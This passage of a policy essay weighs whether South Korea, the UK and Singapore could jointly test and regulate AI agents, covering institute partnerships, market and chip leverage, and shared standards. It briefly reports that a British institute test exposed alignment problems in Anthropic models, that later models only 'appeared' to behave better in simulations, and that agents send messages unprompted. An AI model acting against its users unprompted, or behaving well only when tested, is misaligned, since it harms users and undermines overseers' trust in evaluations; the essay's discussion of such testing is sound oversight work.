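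Companies have also promised to work with Korea's AI Safety Institute. On the day Hassabis met Lee, Google DeepMind said that it would work with the institute "on research and best practices", but it gave no details and did not mention letting the institute test models before release. OpenAI signed a more specific memorandum with the institute in June. It covers methods for evaluating high-risk uses of AI and tests that reflect the Korean language and society, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026).

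Lee also asked DeepMind to become a key partner in the Global AI Hub, which Korea plans to host with international organisations including the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. Lee Sung Jun reports that Hassabis praised the idea and hoped Google would have the chance to take part, which falls short of a commitment. The hub is meant to spread the benefits of AI to more people. It could help poorer countries learn to test agents, but neither the president nor Hassabis is reported to have given it a role in setting limits on agents.

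### The case for starting small

A small group can agree more quickly. If each government independently had a 90% chance of accepting a draft, three governments would all accept it about 73% of the time (0.9³), but all 28 signatories of the Seoul ministers' statement would accept it only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). In practice, governments influence one another, and large groups often reach agreement by weakening the text until nobody objects, which is roughly what happened in Seoul.

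The three countries also have complementary skills. The British institute knows how to investigate serious model failures, while Korea and Singapore have concentrated on the routine office work in which most people will encounter agents. In *Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, Balakrishnan (2026) told a Korean-Singaporean audience in March that their advantage lay in using AI widely and responsibly, not necessarily in building the largest models. A country that uses agents widely is well placed to notice what they do unprompted, even if it doesn't build them.

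However, the record since April doesn't show that three countries can move faster than five or two. A small group has an advantage only if its members want the same thing, and no public document shows that these three have started negotiating a safety framework.

### The case against, and how much influence they have

Most of the leading AI developers are under the jurisdiction of the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese. Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore could ban a model from their own markets, but they couldn't stop its developer from training it or using it internally.

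They also have reasons not to try. The July partnerships described in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026) give Korea leverage in theory, because AI developers need its memory chips. But a threat to withhold the chips would hurt Samsung and SK hynix as well as the developers, and would provoke Washington. Lee seems unlikely to make that threat over an assistant that sends unwanted texts.

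Access to their markets is a more realistic source of influence. The three countries together have about 127 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU. That is enough for Google to want their business, but probably not enough to make it redesign Gemini if the changes were expensive. Korea's current penalties would not be enough either, since the EU's maximum fine is at least several hundred times higher. Requiring public bodies to buy only agents that have passed a joint test might have more effect. A company whose agent failed would lose contracts, and no government would have to ban anything.

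Shared test methods could also spread beyond the three countries. The five standards bodies intend to send their drafts to the main international committee for AI standards, which also includes the United States and China. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A test written by the three countries could therefore end up in the laws of countries that did not help write it. This would take years, and the United States and China could weaken the draft in committee. But companies may find it cheaper to meet one widely used standard than a different one in each country.

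Publicity can work sooner. After the British institute's July test, Anthropic publicly acknowledged alignment problems that no law required it to fix, and its newer models at least appeared to behave better in the institute's simulations. The joint tests of agents can't put the same pressure on a company while the models are anonymous. Anonymity may make governments more willing to share results and companies more willing to help, and it would be unfair to name a product based on a method that is still unreliable. But once the institutes can explain why their scores differ, the case for naming the models will be much stronger.

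Hassabis had an interest in proposing these countries. DeepMind is based in London, Google was about to open its AI Campus in Seoul, and Balakrishnan named Google among the companies with AI centres in Singapore. All three governments want more investment from companies like his, and Google would find it easier to follow one set of rules written by friendly governments than three. This doesn't make the proposal a bad one, and a company with staff in all three countries may be well placed to help them. But DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is American, so even the one leading laboratory based in the group answers to the US government as well as the British one.

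Google could give all three institutes its agents before release and let them publish results that name the products. That would show that it wants more than friendly regulators. A simple first joint test could be to ask Gemini to message someone who shares a name with another contact, and count how often it checks before sending.
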